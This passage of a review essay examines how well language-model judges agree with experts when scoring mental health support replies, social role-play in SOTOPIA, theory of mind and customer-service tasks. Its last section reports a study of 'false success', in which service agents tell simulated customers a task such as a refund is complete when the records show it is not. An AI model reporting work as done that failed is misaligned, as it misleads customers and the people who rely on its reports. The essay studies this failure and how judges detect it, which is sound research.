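All four judges scored empathy higher than the experts did, o4-mini by 0.58 points and GPT-4o by 0.82. On this rubric, a 4 means the reply is warm but could go deeper, and a 5 means it fully acknowledges and validates the person's feelings. The experts' average was close to 4, and GPT-4o's was 4.78.

Badawi and colleagues print the scores for ten replies to one message, from a person who feels self-conscious and thinks of themselves as fat. The expert score for empathy was 3 for seven of the ten. GPT-4o gave a 5 to all nine replies by language models and a 4 to the original reply.

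*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) offers a possible explanation from simulated counselling sessions in Japanese. The judges often justified their scores by citing a respectful tone, a coherent structure and quick planning, even in sessions with little emotional depth. The experts criticised the same sessions for shallow reflection of feelings. Language models write polite, orderly prose by default, so a judge that mistakes these features for empathy will overrate most of the replies they write.

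Models can also inflate scores for practical qualities. GPT-4o scored guidance 0.77 points too high, and its absolute agreement with the experts on guidance (0.48) was about the same as Claude's on empathy (0.47).

Badawi and colleagues suggest correcting such a bias by calibration. Subtracting a constant can correct a system's average score, but it cannot recover differences between replies that the judge scored the same. In the printed example, the expert gave the nine model replies empathy scores of 3, 4 and 5. GPT-4o gave all nine a 5, so its scores would still be equal after subtraction.

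### Ranking systems and scoring single replies

Badawi and colleagues averaged each system's scores over the 1,000 conversations before comparing the judge's averages with the experts'. Each coefficient in the table therefore summarises nine pairs of averages. Most of the random error has cancelled out in these averages, so the coefficients do not measure how well a judge scores a single reply.

Agreement on single replies can be worked out from other figures in the study. For each judge and attribute, Badawi and colleagues list the mean squared error q, the bias b, and the standard deviations of the judge's and the experts' scores, s_J and s_E. The correlation between the two sets of scores is then

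r = (s_J² + s_E² + b² − q) / (2 s_J s_E)

For o4-mini on guidance, the correlation for single replies is 0.61, calculated from a bias of 0.44, a mean squared error of 1.114 and standard deviations that are both 1.081. Its consistency on system averages was 0.95. Across the four judges, the single-reply correlations range from 0.53 to 0.61 on guidance, 0.47 to 0.50 on empathy and 0.36 to 0.52 on safety.

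The attributes stay in roughly the same order, but the differences between them shrink. A judge that ranks systems very well on guidance is only moderately good at identifying which individual replies give good guidance. Such a judge is therefore more reliable for choosing between nine chatbots than for catching a bad reply before a user sees it.

The coefficients are also uncertain because they are based on only nine systems. To measure this uncertainty, Badawi and colleagues drew nine systems at random from the original nine, allowing repeats, and recalculated the coefficient. They did this 1,000 times. GPT-4o's consistency of 0.84 on empathy had a 95% interval from 0.33 to 0.89, so its ranking of systems by empathy could be anything from poor to good. Claude's interval on guidance was narrower, from 0.76 to 0.98.

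The original replies from the datasets probably explain much of this uncertainty. Each judge scored them alongside the replies of eight models, skipping one model that was either itself or related to it. The reported averages imply that the experts gave the original replies only about 2.8 for empathy, while the weakest model received 3.62. That gap accounts for about two thirds of the variance in the experts' empathy averages. A random draw of nine sources with replacement misses any given source about 35% of the time, and without the original replies, the judge and experts have much smaller differences to agree on. High consistency on empathy may therefore show mainly that judges, like the experts, preferred the models' replies to the original ones.

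### Safety scores near the top of the scale

Safety had low coefficients, but it also had the smallest mean squared error of the seven attributes with every judge. Both results are largely due to a ceiling effect. The experts gave all nine models an average above 4.4 out of 5 for safety, and in the printed example the expert and all four judges gave every reply a 5. In a companion study, *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses* (Badawi, Laskar and colleagues, 2026), two experts rated replies to 500 messages. Their safety ratings averaged 4.89, and all nine models scored above 4.5.

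For two raters, the consistency coefficient is

ICC for consistency = (MS_systems − MS_error) / (MS_systems + MS_error)

MS_systems is a mean square that grows with the differences between the systems' averages. MS_error is the mean square of the disagreement that remains after allowing for one rater's greater leniency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that MS_error is 0.02 for two qualities. If MS_systems is 0.40 for the first quality, consistency is 0.38/0.42, or 0.90. If it is 0.05 for the second, consistency is 0.03/0.07, or 0.43. The raters' errors are the same size for both, but the systems are so similar on the second quality that these errors can change how the systems rank.

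The real figures for o4-mini are more extreme. Its error mean square was lower on safety (0.018) than on guidance (0.024), but the mean square for systems was 0.031 on safety and 0.890 on guidance. If the systems had differed as much on safety as they did on guidance, and o4-mini's errors on safety had stayed the same, its consistency on safety would have been 0.96 instead of 0.26. However, a judge might make larger errors on replies that are really dangerous.

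The small squared error doesn't prove the judges are skilled either. On safety, the four judges had a mean squared error of between 0.45 and 0.55 against the experts, only somewhat lower than the roughly 0.6 that a program would have had if it gave every reply a 5.

The judges were also too lenient, which the ceiling does not explain. On the replies that o4-mini scored, the experts deducted an average of 0.28 points for safety, while o4-mini deducted 0.03. It evidently missed or did not penalize most of what the experts objected to. Leniency matters more for safety than for other qualities, because a safety score is meant to find the rare bad reply.

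Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ES-MemEval*, observed the same ceiling effect while testing chatbots that support one person over many months. They had GPT-4o rate whole dialogues from 1 to 5 for memory, personalisation and emotional support, and compared its ratings with human ratings on a sample of 30 dialogues. For a chatbot version given the user's full history, GPT-4o and the human raters agreed exactly 70% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.57. A version given only the most relevant past sessions did better, averaging 4.90 from GPT-4o on each of the three qualities. Exact agreement rose to 86.7% for this version, but kappa fell to 0.19.

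Chen and colleagues plausibly attribute the low kappa to human ratings clustering at the maximum. The high exact agreement, which they cite as showing that the judge captures meaningful distinctions, is weak evidence of that when most of the ratings are 5s. When the same judge checked answers to factual questions against a reference answer, kappa was 0.72 for one version and 0.69 for the other.

### Experts and rubrics for safety

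A fairer test of safety judgements needs replies that differ in safety and experts who agree on which ones are unsafe. Such agreement can be hard to get. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies to invented messages that varied in clinical severity. Their intraclass correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight factors they rated, and they agreed least on suicide and self-harm.

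The psychiatrists also differed systematically, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one put safety first, another cared more about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave weight to cultural background. Averaging their scores would produce a reference that matched none of the three psychiatrists' own judgments.

Narrower questions seem to help models judge safety more reliably. *VERA-MH* (2026) describes a safety benchmark in which clinicians rate simulated conversations using a rubric with a fixed sequence of questions. After training on the rubric, the clinicians reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 with one another. Once the developers had narrowed the questions, model judges reached at least 0.77 with the clinicians. Models can therefore judge some aspects of safety about as consistently as clinicians, at least when the rubric specifies what to look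 for. The rubric in MentalAlign-70k instead has one overall safety score, on which a safe reply gets a 4 rather than a 5 if it could have been more cautious.

### Comparing conversations

If inflated scores and crowded scales cause much of the trouble, comparing two conversations might avoid it. Madani and Srihari (2025) tested this approach in *ESC-Judge*, with a rubric taken from Clara Hill's three-stage model of counselling. The helper explores the person's thoughts and feelings, then helps them gain insight, and finally helps them plan action. The rubric has three criteria for each stage.

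Madani and Srihari had 25 simulated help-seekers each talk to six support systems, which were three language models, each with and without instructions based on Hill's model. The judge, o1-mini, compared pairs of conversations with the same help-seeker and chose the better one on each of nine criteria. It judged each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. Two PhD-level annotators compared 100 of the pairs on the same criteria.

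Madani and Srihari report that, with ties excluded, the judge's choices matched the annotators' in 85% of cases on exploration, 83% on insight and 86% on action. These figures are from the abstract; the results section has 86% for exploration and 85% for action. Either way, the judge seems to do about equally well on the emotional and practical parts of counselling.

The three percentages come from very few cases, with 24 matches out of 28 on exploration, 24 out of 29 on insight and 23 out of 27 on action. For exploration, the true rate could lie between about 69% and 94%. The cases also appear to be verdicts on pairs of systems, since Madani and Srihari averaged the choices over criteria and help-seekers first. Six systems form only 15 pairs, so two annotators would give at most 30 verdicts per stage.

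On individual conversations, with at least 230 per stage, the judge's agreement with the annotators again varied by stage, at 88% for exploration, 73% for insight and 74% for action. On single criteria, agreement was 91% for empathic understanding, 72% for brainstorming and weighing options, and 58% for assessing whether the person was ready for insight. Guessing would give 50%.

Comparison therefore does not remove the difference between qualities. In this study, the judge did better on empathy than on practical help, the reverse of the order found in MentalAlign-70k. The reversal may again depend on how much the systems differed. In nine of the 15 pairs, one system had instructions based on Hill's model and the other did not. The instructed systems asked about feelings where the others tended to offer lists of advice, so it was easy to pick which system was better at exploration. In the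 judge's comparisons, the instructions made the least difference on action.

Comparing two conversations removes the effect of inflated scores, at least if the judge overrates both by the same amount. This fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that a judge's comparisons matched untrained observers' choices better than its scores did. But when two replies are equally safe, the judge should call a tie, and a match rate that leaves out ties doesn't measure whether it does.

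### Depth and adherence to a counselling method

A ceiling effect in the experts' ratings cannot explain every failure. In *StoryMI*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated counselling sessions in the style of motivational interviewing, a method that helps clients find their own reasons to change. Two experts with a background in clinical psychology and two model judges, GPT-5-Nano and GLM-5, rated 120 of the sessions on six qualities. The table shows how closely each judge's scores correlated with the experts'.

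| Quality | GPT-5-Nano | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress towards a resolution | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Depth of psychological insight | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Adherence to motivational interviewing | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Coherence | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Naturalness | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Empathy | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The result for adherence is the most informative because the experts agreed with each other more on this quality than on any of the other five, with a weighted kappa of 0.79. The sessions must therefore have differed in ways that trained people could recognise, and both judges largely missed these differences. The cause is less clear for empathy, because the experts' average score was above 4.9 for two of the six models that generated the sessions, so there was little difference to detect among those models' sessions.

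The qualities judges failed on also included both emotional and practical ones. Empathy is emotional, and adherence is largely a planning quality because it concerns the choice of technique from one turn to the next. Judges did better on depth (whether the dialogue gets beyond surface remarks) and progress (whether it moves forward without repeating itself), which Meng and colleagues describe as observable in the dialogue.

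A judge can be badly wrong even on those two qualities. In one session, the client keeps describing the same breathing exercise and the counsellor keeps answering with variations on "That sounds like a solid plan". The human ratings were 2 for progress, empathy and adherence, and 1 for naturalness, but the judge gave all four a 5. In another session, the counsellor varied the technique and helped the client work out how to pause before acting. The human ratings for progress and naturalness were both 5, but the judge scored this session lower than the first on both.

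Each of the counsellor's replies in the poor session is supportive when read alone, but the replies are repetitive, which becomes clear only over several turns. A judge that responds mainly to the tone of individual replies would miss the repetition. A focus on tone would also fit the judges' praise for respectful tone in the Japanese sessions. Meng and colleagues did not test this explanation, but one could do so by replacing some of the repeated replies with apt questions, keeping the tone unchanged, and seeing whether the adherence score rises.

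## Judging social goals and the reading of other people's minds

Counselling rubrics mix planning with comfort, so they show only indirectly how well judges score planning. Role-played conversations in which each player has a private goal test this more directly, because a rater can check whether each player got what they wanted from the other. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used environment for such conversations. Judges there are good at recognising whether a player reached a goal. There is much less evidence on whether they can tell if the player understood the other person, and they did badly on the closest test so far.

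### SOTOPIA and its seven dimensions

A SOTOPIA task consists of a scenario, two characters and a private goal for each. In one scenario, a man is selling an antique chair for $100. His goal is to get $90, and the buyer's is to pay $80. The characters also have personalities, occupations and secrets. Friends, relatives and partners know everything about each other except the secrets, while strangers know nothing. The players, who can be models or people, take turns to speak, gesture, act, stay silent or leave. An episode ends when one of them leaves or after 20 turns.

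A rater then scores each character on seven dimensions. Zhou and colleagues gave crowd workers and GPT-4 the same instructions for 200 episodes and compared GPT-4's scores with the workers' average scores. The workers agreed moderately with one another, at 0.503 on Randolph's kappa, a version of kappa that calculates chance agreement as if raters used all categories equally often. The table gives the Pearson correlations between GPT-4's scores and the workers' averages.

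| Dimension | What the rater scores | Scale | Model players | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | How far the character achieved its private goal | 0 to 10 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | Short-term and long-term gains | −5 to 5 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | Effect on the relationship and on the character's reputation | −5 to 5 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | Natural behaviour that fits the character | 0 to 10 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
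| Social rules | Breaches of norms or laws | −10 to 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge | New and important information gained | 0 to 10 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Secret | Whether the character kept its secrets | −10 to 0 | 0.22 | none given |

The judge was a GPT-4 version from June 2023, so these numbers don't show how well current judges perform. The differences between dimensions are more likely to still hold.

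Zhou and colleagues conclude that the correlations dropped for human players on every dimension except the goal, but in their table the correlation for social rules rose and the one for relationship fell only slightly. People also played at most 80 of the characters. With a sample of that size, the true correlation for knowledge could be anywhere from about −0.03 to 0.39, and only the drop on financial benefits is clearly larger than chance would produce.

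Judgments of goal completion probably stayed reliable because the evidence is the same whoever plays. The instructions name a price, and the transcript usually shows the price the players agreed on. On some other dimensions, the human players differed too little for a judge to rank them. The model players' average believability ranged from 9.28 for GPT-4 to 6.17 for the much weaker MPT-30b-chat, while human players averaged 9.10 with human partners and 9.15 with GPT-4. Human players averaged 0 for secrets, the top of the scale, which presumably explains the missing correlation there. They averaged about 6 out of 10 on goals, because they played only the hardest tasks, so their scores had room to differ. People also wrote 16.8 words per turn, compared with 45.5 for GPT-4, so the judge had less text from which to infer their manners or motives.

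When GPT-4 disagreed with the workers, it usually gave the higher score. Its scores on secrets and social rules were often higher than any human score. Badawi and colleagues found similar leniency on safety.

### Later checks on outcomes

Later papers have often cited the 2023 comparison to justify using a different judge from the one it tested. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) cites it to support using GPT-4o as a judge. Claude 4.0 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B also ranked the paper's new training method above an older one, but the paper warns that these two judges had not been validated against human ratings in SOTOPIA. Strictly, GPT-4o had not been either.

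*Sentipolis* (2026) includes a new comparison between its judge and graduate-level linguists, who rated a sample of simulated social behaviour with the same rubric. On believability, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81 among the linguists and 0.73 between them and the judge. The comparison produced no usable figure for social rules because the sample contained almost no violations.

The strongest later evidence comes from games, where the rules decide who won. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) had ten models play 22 social games and had a judge score the players with SOTOPIA's rubric. For pairs of players from the same game, the judge's scores agreed with the result 92.5% of the time, counting the judge's ties as half. The judge's ranking of the ten models had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking by results. Judges can therefore recognise outcomes very well, at least where the transcript makes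 the winner fairly clear.

He and colleagues also provide some evidence on keeping secrets, the dimension on which GPT-4 did worst in 2023. Across the ten models, the judge's scores for keeping secrets correlated at 0.67 with a test of tracking what other people know and at 0.77 with a test of handling private information, but at only 0.10 and 0.09 with two tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The scores therefore seem to reflect discretion more than general ability, although ten models is a small sample.

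Outcomes are harder to observe when the goal is to change someone's mind. For *ToMAP* (2025), human experts read 100 conversations in which one model tried to persuade another, and inferred the second model's final opinion on a five-point scale. In 78% of cases, their answer matched the opinion the model had reported (kappa 0.725). Careful readers can thus often infer this outcome from the text, but the check did not include model judges.

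### Outcome, model of the other person and plan

A speaker can reach a goal by understanding the other person or by luck. Suppose Marta is selling a bicycle and wants at least $300. Jonas, the buyer, starts a new job on Monday, has no other way to get there and would pay up to $400. Marta thinks he is a collector. She tells him that the paint is original, that few of these bicycles are left and that she won't go below $380. Jonas doesn't care about the paint. He asks whether he can ride the bicycle home tonight, and when she says yes, he pays.

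Marta achieved her goal, so the outcome deserves a high score. But her model of Jonas (her beliefs about what he knows, believes and wants) was wrong. Her plan was sound given that model, because stressing rarity is a sensible way to hold a price with a collector. A judge that inferred her understanding of Jonas from the price would wrongly conclude that she had read him correctly.

If Marta had realised that Jonas needed a bicycle by Monday but offered him $100 off before he asked, her model of him would have been correct but her plan poor. If she had instead followed a good plan and stressed that the bicycle was ready to ride, but Jonas had only $250, she would still have missed her goal.

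A reader can recognize some planning failures without knowing what a speaker believes. Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-4, playing a buyer with a target price of $454, sometimes opened by offering exactly $454, so haggling could only push the price above its target. Human players opened at $400.

It can be impossible to tell whether a model succeeded through insight. In SocialGym, the small model Qwen3-1.7B came last overall but first in Sheriff of Nottingham, in which one player decides whose bags to inspect for contraband. When merchants offered a bribe, their bags contained contraband 85% of the time, and Qwen3-1.7B inspected 84% of those bags. It may have understood what a bribe implied, or it may have inspected most bags whether or not there was a bribe. Its play in Werewolves, where villagers try to identify hidden enemies, does not suggest much insight. Only 16% of its votes as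 a villager went to a werewolf, compared with 43% under random voting.

Winning also depends more on understanding other players in some games than in others. Across the ten models, ratings in games with hidden roles correlated at 0.90 and 0.87 with two theory-of-mind tests. The correlations for economic games, which include bargaining, were −0.09 and 0.41. The economic ratings are less reliable because they rest on only two competitive games, but the difference is large. Even if a judge scored every negotiation outcome correctly, the scores might tell us little about theory of mind.

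Psychologists draw a related distinction between explicit theory of mind (identifying what someone believes or wants) and applied theory of mind (using that knowledge to predict or evaluate what people do). *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that people with certain clinical profiles can do the first but not the second. *SimpleToM* (2024) illustrates the difference with a can of crisps that has gone mouldy inside. Buying the can is reasonable only for a shopper who doesn't know about the mould. A judge needs explicit theory of mind to check Marta's beliefs about Jonas, and applied theory of mind to decide whether her sales pitch made sense given those beliefs.

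None of SOTOPIA's seven dimensions measures how accurately a speaker understands the other person. The knowledge dimension comes closest, since Marta would earn points for finding out about Monday. But she would earn them even if she didn't see what it implies about the price Jonas would pay.

### How the ToMA study checked its judges

In *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained small models, which they call ToMA, to write down both speakers' mental states before each reply. To produce training examples, they had a model write two hypotheses about the speakers' mental states at a given point in a conversation, and two possible replies for each hypothesis. A simulation then continued the conversation for up to four turns, and Gemini Flash scored how well both speakers had achieved their goals. Hwang and colleagues kept the combinations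 of hypothesis and reply with an average score of at least 9 out of 10, or the best one if none reached 9.

This procedure selects hypotheses that lead to good outcomes, whether or not they are true. Marta's belief that Jonas was a collector could easily have become a training example. Hwang and colleagues define a useful mental state as one that helps the model reason about its partner and advance its goals, and they say they do not try to recover a single correct state.

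On SOTOPIA's hard scenarios, the main judge, GPT-5-mini, gave the untrained 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 an average goal score of 5.26. The average rose to 5.86 when the model was only prompted to write down mental states, and to 6.32 after the full training. It is unclear how far to trust these scores.

Hwang and colleagues first repeated the scoring with Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-3.1 and a Qwen3 model. Like the original judge, all three gave ToMA a higher overall average than the untrained model, for all three models the researchers trained. Correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.58 to 0.68. The judges agreed less when comparing ToMA with closer alternatives. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Gemini and DeepSeek scored a version trained only to write mental states higher than ToMA, and Gemini also scored ToMA slightly below the untrained model with the prompt.

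The judges also used the scales differently. Gemini gave the untrained 3-billion-parameter model an average of 6.86 out of 10 for knowledge gained, while DeepSeek gave it 1.73. They also disagreed on whether ToMA improved that model's knowledge score. DeepSeek's score rose by 0.38 and GPT-5-mini's by 0.02, while Gemini's fell by 0.18 and Qwen3's by 0.13. The agreement between judges therefore supports the claim that ToMA improved on the untrained models overall, but not any particular score. It also can't rule out a bias the judges share.

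In the second check, Hwang and colleagues sampled 25 of GPT-5-mini's evaluations and asked three people whether the judge's reasons were valid. A majority found the reasons valid in 84% of cases for the goal, 100% for relationship and 96% for knowledge, an average of 93.3%. The three people agreed with one another 90.7% of the time. The share of valid reasons was lowest for the goal, which is the quality the training targets. With only 21 of 25 cases found valid, the true rate could lie between about 65% and 94%. People may also accept a plausible reason for a score they would not have given themselves.

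These checks did not directly test how well models judge theory of mind. People assessed the judge's reasons for its scores on goals, relationships and knowledge, but not whether the trained model's guesses about its partner were true. Hwang and colleagues report that, at 7 billion parameters, 82.4% of the mental states ToMA wrote were about its partner, compared with 77.7% for the prompted model. They suggest that ToMA infers other people's mental states better, but these percentages don't measure whether its guesses are accurate. Researchers could have checked accuracy directly by comparing a model's guess about its partner's goal with the private goal that SOTOPIA records for each character.

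### Can judges infer mental states themselves?

A judge can assess one speaker's understanding of another only if it can work out for itself what the other speaker wants. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, tested this ability on six recorded dialogues with 1,142 utterances. In each dialogue, a searcher looked for boxes and moved blocks while a director with an incomplete map gave instructions over an audio link. After every utterance, o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma recorded what each speaker believed, aimed to do and had agreed to do. Human annotators without video did the same, and annotators with video from the searcher's head camera produced the reference record.

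A model judge then compared each record with the reference and listed the discrepancies, such as missing beliefs, unsupported beliefs and contradictions. It found 3,398 discrepancies for Claude, 1,265 each for o3-mini and Gemma, and 1,578 for the people without video. By this count, o3-mini and Gemma seem to have done better than the people.

A manual check of the judges' work on the first dialogue casts doubt on that comparison. Each model had judged its own record, and Claude had also judged the people's.

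| Author of the record | Judge | Discrepancies checked | Confirmed as real | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | o3-mini | 177 | 155 | 88% |
| Gemma | Gemma | 186 | 147 | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 528 | 383 | 73% |
| People without video | Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 98 | 52% |

After this correction, the people made the fewest errors. Claude was right about 73% of the discrepancies it found in its own record and 52% of those it found in the people's. It may have had trouble recognising a correct belief stated in someone else's words, although one dialogue is too little to establish this. The check covers only discrepancies that the judges reported, so it doesn't show how many they missed.

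According to Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, the models' errors clustered around hesitations, false starts and references to places. The models also tended to add beliefs that the dialogue didn't support. Some discrepancies, however, come from missing information. If the searcher sees a box and doesn't mention it, no reader of the transcript can know about it. A judge of ordinary phone calls or meetings would have the same problem.

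*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on real conversations between people in counselling, emotional support and persuasion. In one task, the model read an excerpt and chose the best of four descriptions of what a speaker believed, wanted, intended, felt or knew, or how far the speaker trusted the other person. In a harder task, the model received only a description of these mental states and chose which of four continuations of the conversation fitted them. The table shows the range of scores across the three types of conversation.

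| Model | Inferring mental states | Forecasting from mental states |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% to 99% | 80% to 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% to 97% | 20% to 38% |
| GPT-5 | 93% to 95% | 15% to 17% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% to 99% | 10% to 12% |
| Mistral 24B | 61% to 74% | 5% to 8% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

Most models identified mental states well, though several had trouble with trust. GPT-5 scored 84% on trust and at least 95% on each of the other five attributes. Untrained people scored 24% to 32% on the same task. Yadav and colleagues attribute these low scores to long, specialised conversations and lapses in concentration, so the scores are a poor guide to how well attentive readers can do.

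A model with no forecasting ability would score about 25% on the forecasting task, so a score of 10% means that something consistently led the model to choose wrong answers. GPT-4o wrote the wrong continuations to resemble the real ones, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that traces of its style may remain. For example, the invented continuations may follow the description more literally than real people do. When Yadav and colleagues instead used excerpts from unrelated conversations as the wrong answers, the models they retested scored between 50% and 95%.

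The task is at least partly solvable. A professional counsellor correctly answered all 20 forecasting questions in a sample, and a second expert, who co-authored the study, got 80% right. Gemini 3 Pro also got 80%, so not all language models have this weakness.

A model used as a judge in practice has an easier task than this because it can read the conversation. The models did better as Yadav and colleagues restored more of the conversation, but the researchers suspect that the models were then matching topics instead of reasoning about mental states. The result still matters for judging plans, since a model may correctly identify what Jonas wants and yet misjudge which sales pitch would suit him. A test of only whether the model can identify what he wants would not reveal this error.

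A model can answer a question correctly and still be mistaken about who knows what. In an example from *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026), Alice moves a ball from a box to a basket after Bob has left. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, but still get wrong where Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is. Bawatneh and colleagues asked models to list the relevant beliefs of every character in 895 short stories. The best model reached an F1 of only 61.6%, and models did worse when they had to work out which facts each character knew.

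This matters for a judge because its prompt may contain both sides' private instructions. The judge has the information about Jonas's new job from the start, but Marta doesn't. If the judge doesn't account for that difference, it may blame her for ignoring a deadline she couldn't have known about.

### Direct tests of judges

A good plan also depends on predicting what listeners will conclude from a message. *SNEAK* (2026) compares how people and three older open models judge what an ally or an opponent could infer from the same message. The models' probabilities correlated with the share of human votes at 0.61 for the ally and 0.39 for the opponent. Their top choice matched the people's in 89% of cases for the ally and 67% for the opponent. The models were less reliable at judging what an opponent could infer, which a judge of secret-keeping must estimate.

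*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest to testing judges on a speaker's theory of mind. In this benchmark, a model plays a character in a social scene. Before it replies, it writes out its reasoning about mental states under seven headings: emotions, desires, intentions, perceptions, knowledge, beliefs and non-literal communication. In one scene, a successful founder meets a former colleague whose department is losing staff, and the founder isn't sure whether to talk about work.

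Trained annotators compare two models' outputs for the same scene. They give separate verdicts on each of the seven headings, the reasoning as a whole and the reply, so the benchmark assesses a speaker's understanding of others separately from the behaviour that follows. Wang and colleagues required the headings because annotators in a pilot study had struggled to rate free-form reasoning.

To test language models as judges, three experts labelled 152 comparisons as a win for the first output, a win for the second, both good or both poor. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max chose the experts' label in 43% to 45% of cases, while individual human annotators did so in 84%. The models' written explanations matched the experts' in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 76% for the annotators. With 152 items, the sampling error for each model is about 8 percentage points either way,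 which is too little to explain the gap.

These judges did far worse than the one in He and colleagues' games. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one test had four possible labels and the other mostly involved identifying who had won. But each output in Social Arena is a single turn, so the judge has to assess the reasoning and the reply without a final result from which to infer that the speaker understood the situation.

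The low accuracy does not show that judges are specifically bad at assessing theory of mind, because the main results give each judge a single figure that combines errors about mental states with errors about behaviour. Some of the errors may also come from judges choosing a winner where the experts thought both outputs were good or both poor. The annotators had training in the procedure, which may account for part of their lead.

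Social Arena also gives judges a written account of what the speaker thinks about the other person, which they lack in ordinary conversation. A judge reading Marta's sale would have to infer her beliefs from her remarks about paint and rarity. No published study may yet have tested judges on this task against a record of what the other person really wanted. Researchers could do so by changing what Marta assumes about Jonas, keeping the final price at $380, and checking whether the judge's score for her understanding changes.

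## Judging whether information was exchanged and the task done

The judges in Social Arena saw a speaker's reasoning and one reply, but no final result. Customer service does produce a final result, such as a changed or unchanged booking, so researchers can check a judge's verdict against the company's records instead of another reader's opinion. In the main study to do this, five judges were little better than chance at distinguishing real successes from failures that the agent had reported as successes. Judges have done much better when given a list of specific things to look for, but those studies compared their verdicts with those of human readers, not with records.

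### Grading by the state of a database

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates service desks for an airline, a shop and a phone company. A language model acts as the agent, with the company's policy and tools for looking up or changing records. The airline's database holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions about what to ask for. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state that the correct actions would have produced. In airline and retail tasks, a second rule-based check requires the agent to have told the customer certain facts, such as a flight time (*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, 2026).

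In the phone company's tasks, the customer has tools too. A customer without mobile data may need to turn off airplane mode, which the agent can't do for them. The program then checks the state of the simulated phone. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower when it had to guide a customer than when it controlled every tool itself, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower. The final state therefore partly reflects how well an agent communicates, even though nobody grades its messages.

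Faults in a task can make its grades unreliable. Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page reports known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the first version of the benchmark, including wrong answer keys and contradictions with the airline's policy. The maintainers released further corrected task sets in March 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*. Simulated robot tasks have similar problems. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes an analysis of 413 failed episodes, of which 79 failed on a criterion missing from the instructions and 19 on a check that contradicted them.

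The simulated customers also make mistakes. Annotators found customer errors that made the task impossible in 13% of the airline conversations they read, 12% of the retail ones and 6% of the telecom ones. The scoring program counts these conversations as failures by the agent. It also doesn't check how the agent reached the final state or whether the customer was satisfied. Real customers have rated their satisfaction on tasks from the earlier tau-bench.

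### False success

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, used this kind of grading to study "false success", in which an agent reports that a task is done when the records show otherwise. For example, an agent might tell a customer that a $686 refund is on its way when the database contains no refund.

The data are 9,876 conversations from the benchmark's public leaderboard, in which agents based on eight models served simulated customers. Of these, 1,730 failed the database check. Advani sorted these failures by searching each closing message for set phrases. Phrases such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set" counted as claims of success, while wording such as "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a person counted as an admission of failure. A failed conversation was a false success if its closing message contained only claims, an honest failure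 if it contained only admissions, and ambiguous if it contained both or neither.

| Domain | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The share of false successes among failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The second model reasons at length before answering, but it tended to conclude that an action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

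Advani then asked five judges whether the agent had completed the customer's task and how confident they were. Advani gave each judge five prompts. In three of them, the judge read the whole conversation, the conversation without its closing message, or only the customer's requests and the tool records. In the other two, it read the whole conversation and went through a checklist or reviewed each turn before answering. Three of the judges also got a sixth prompt that added the full task specification, including the list of expected actions. The table shows the AUROC for telling false successes from real ones, where guessing gives 0.5.

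| Judge | Whole conversation | No closing message | Tool records only | Checklist | Turn by turn | With specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.576 | 0.590 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | 0.517 | 0.535 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.538 | 0.500 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.494 | 0.458 | 0.529 |
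| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | 0.522 | 0.513 | not tested |

The best AUROC was 0.640. The judges' sample had 295 conversations, and each AUROC was calculated from about 200 of them, roughly 95 false successes and 105 real ones. At that size, the true value for the best result could be between about 0.56 and 0.72. The sample is large enough to show that these judges did poorly but too small to rank most of the prompts.

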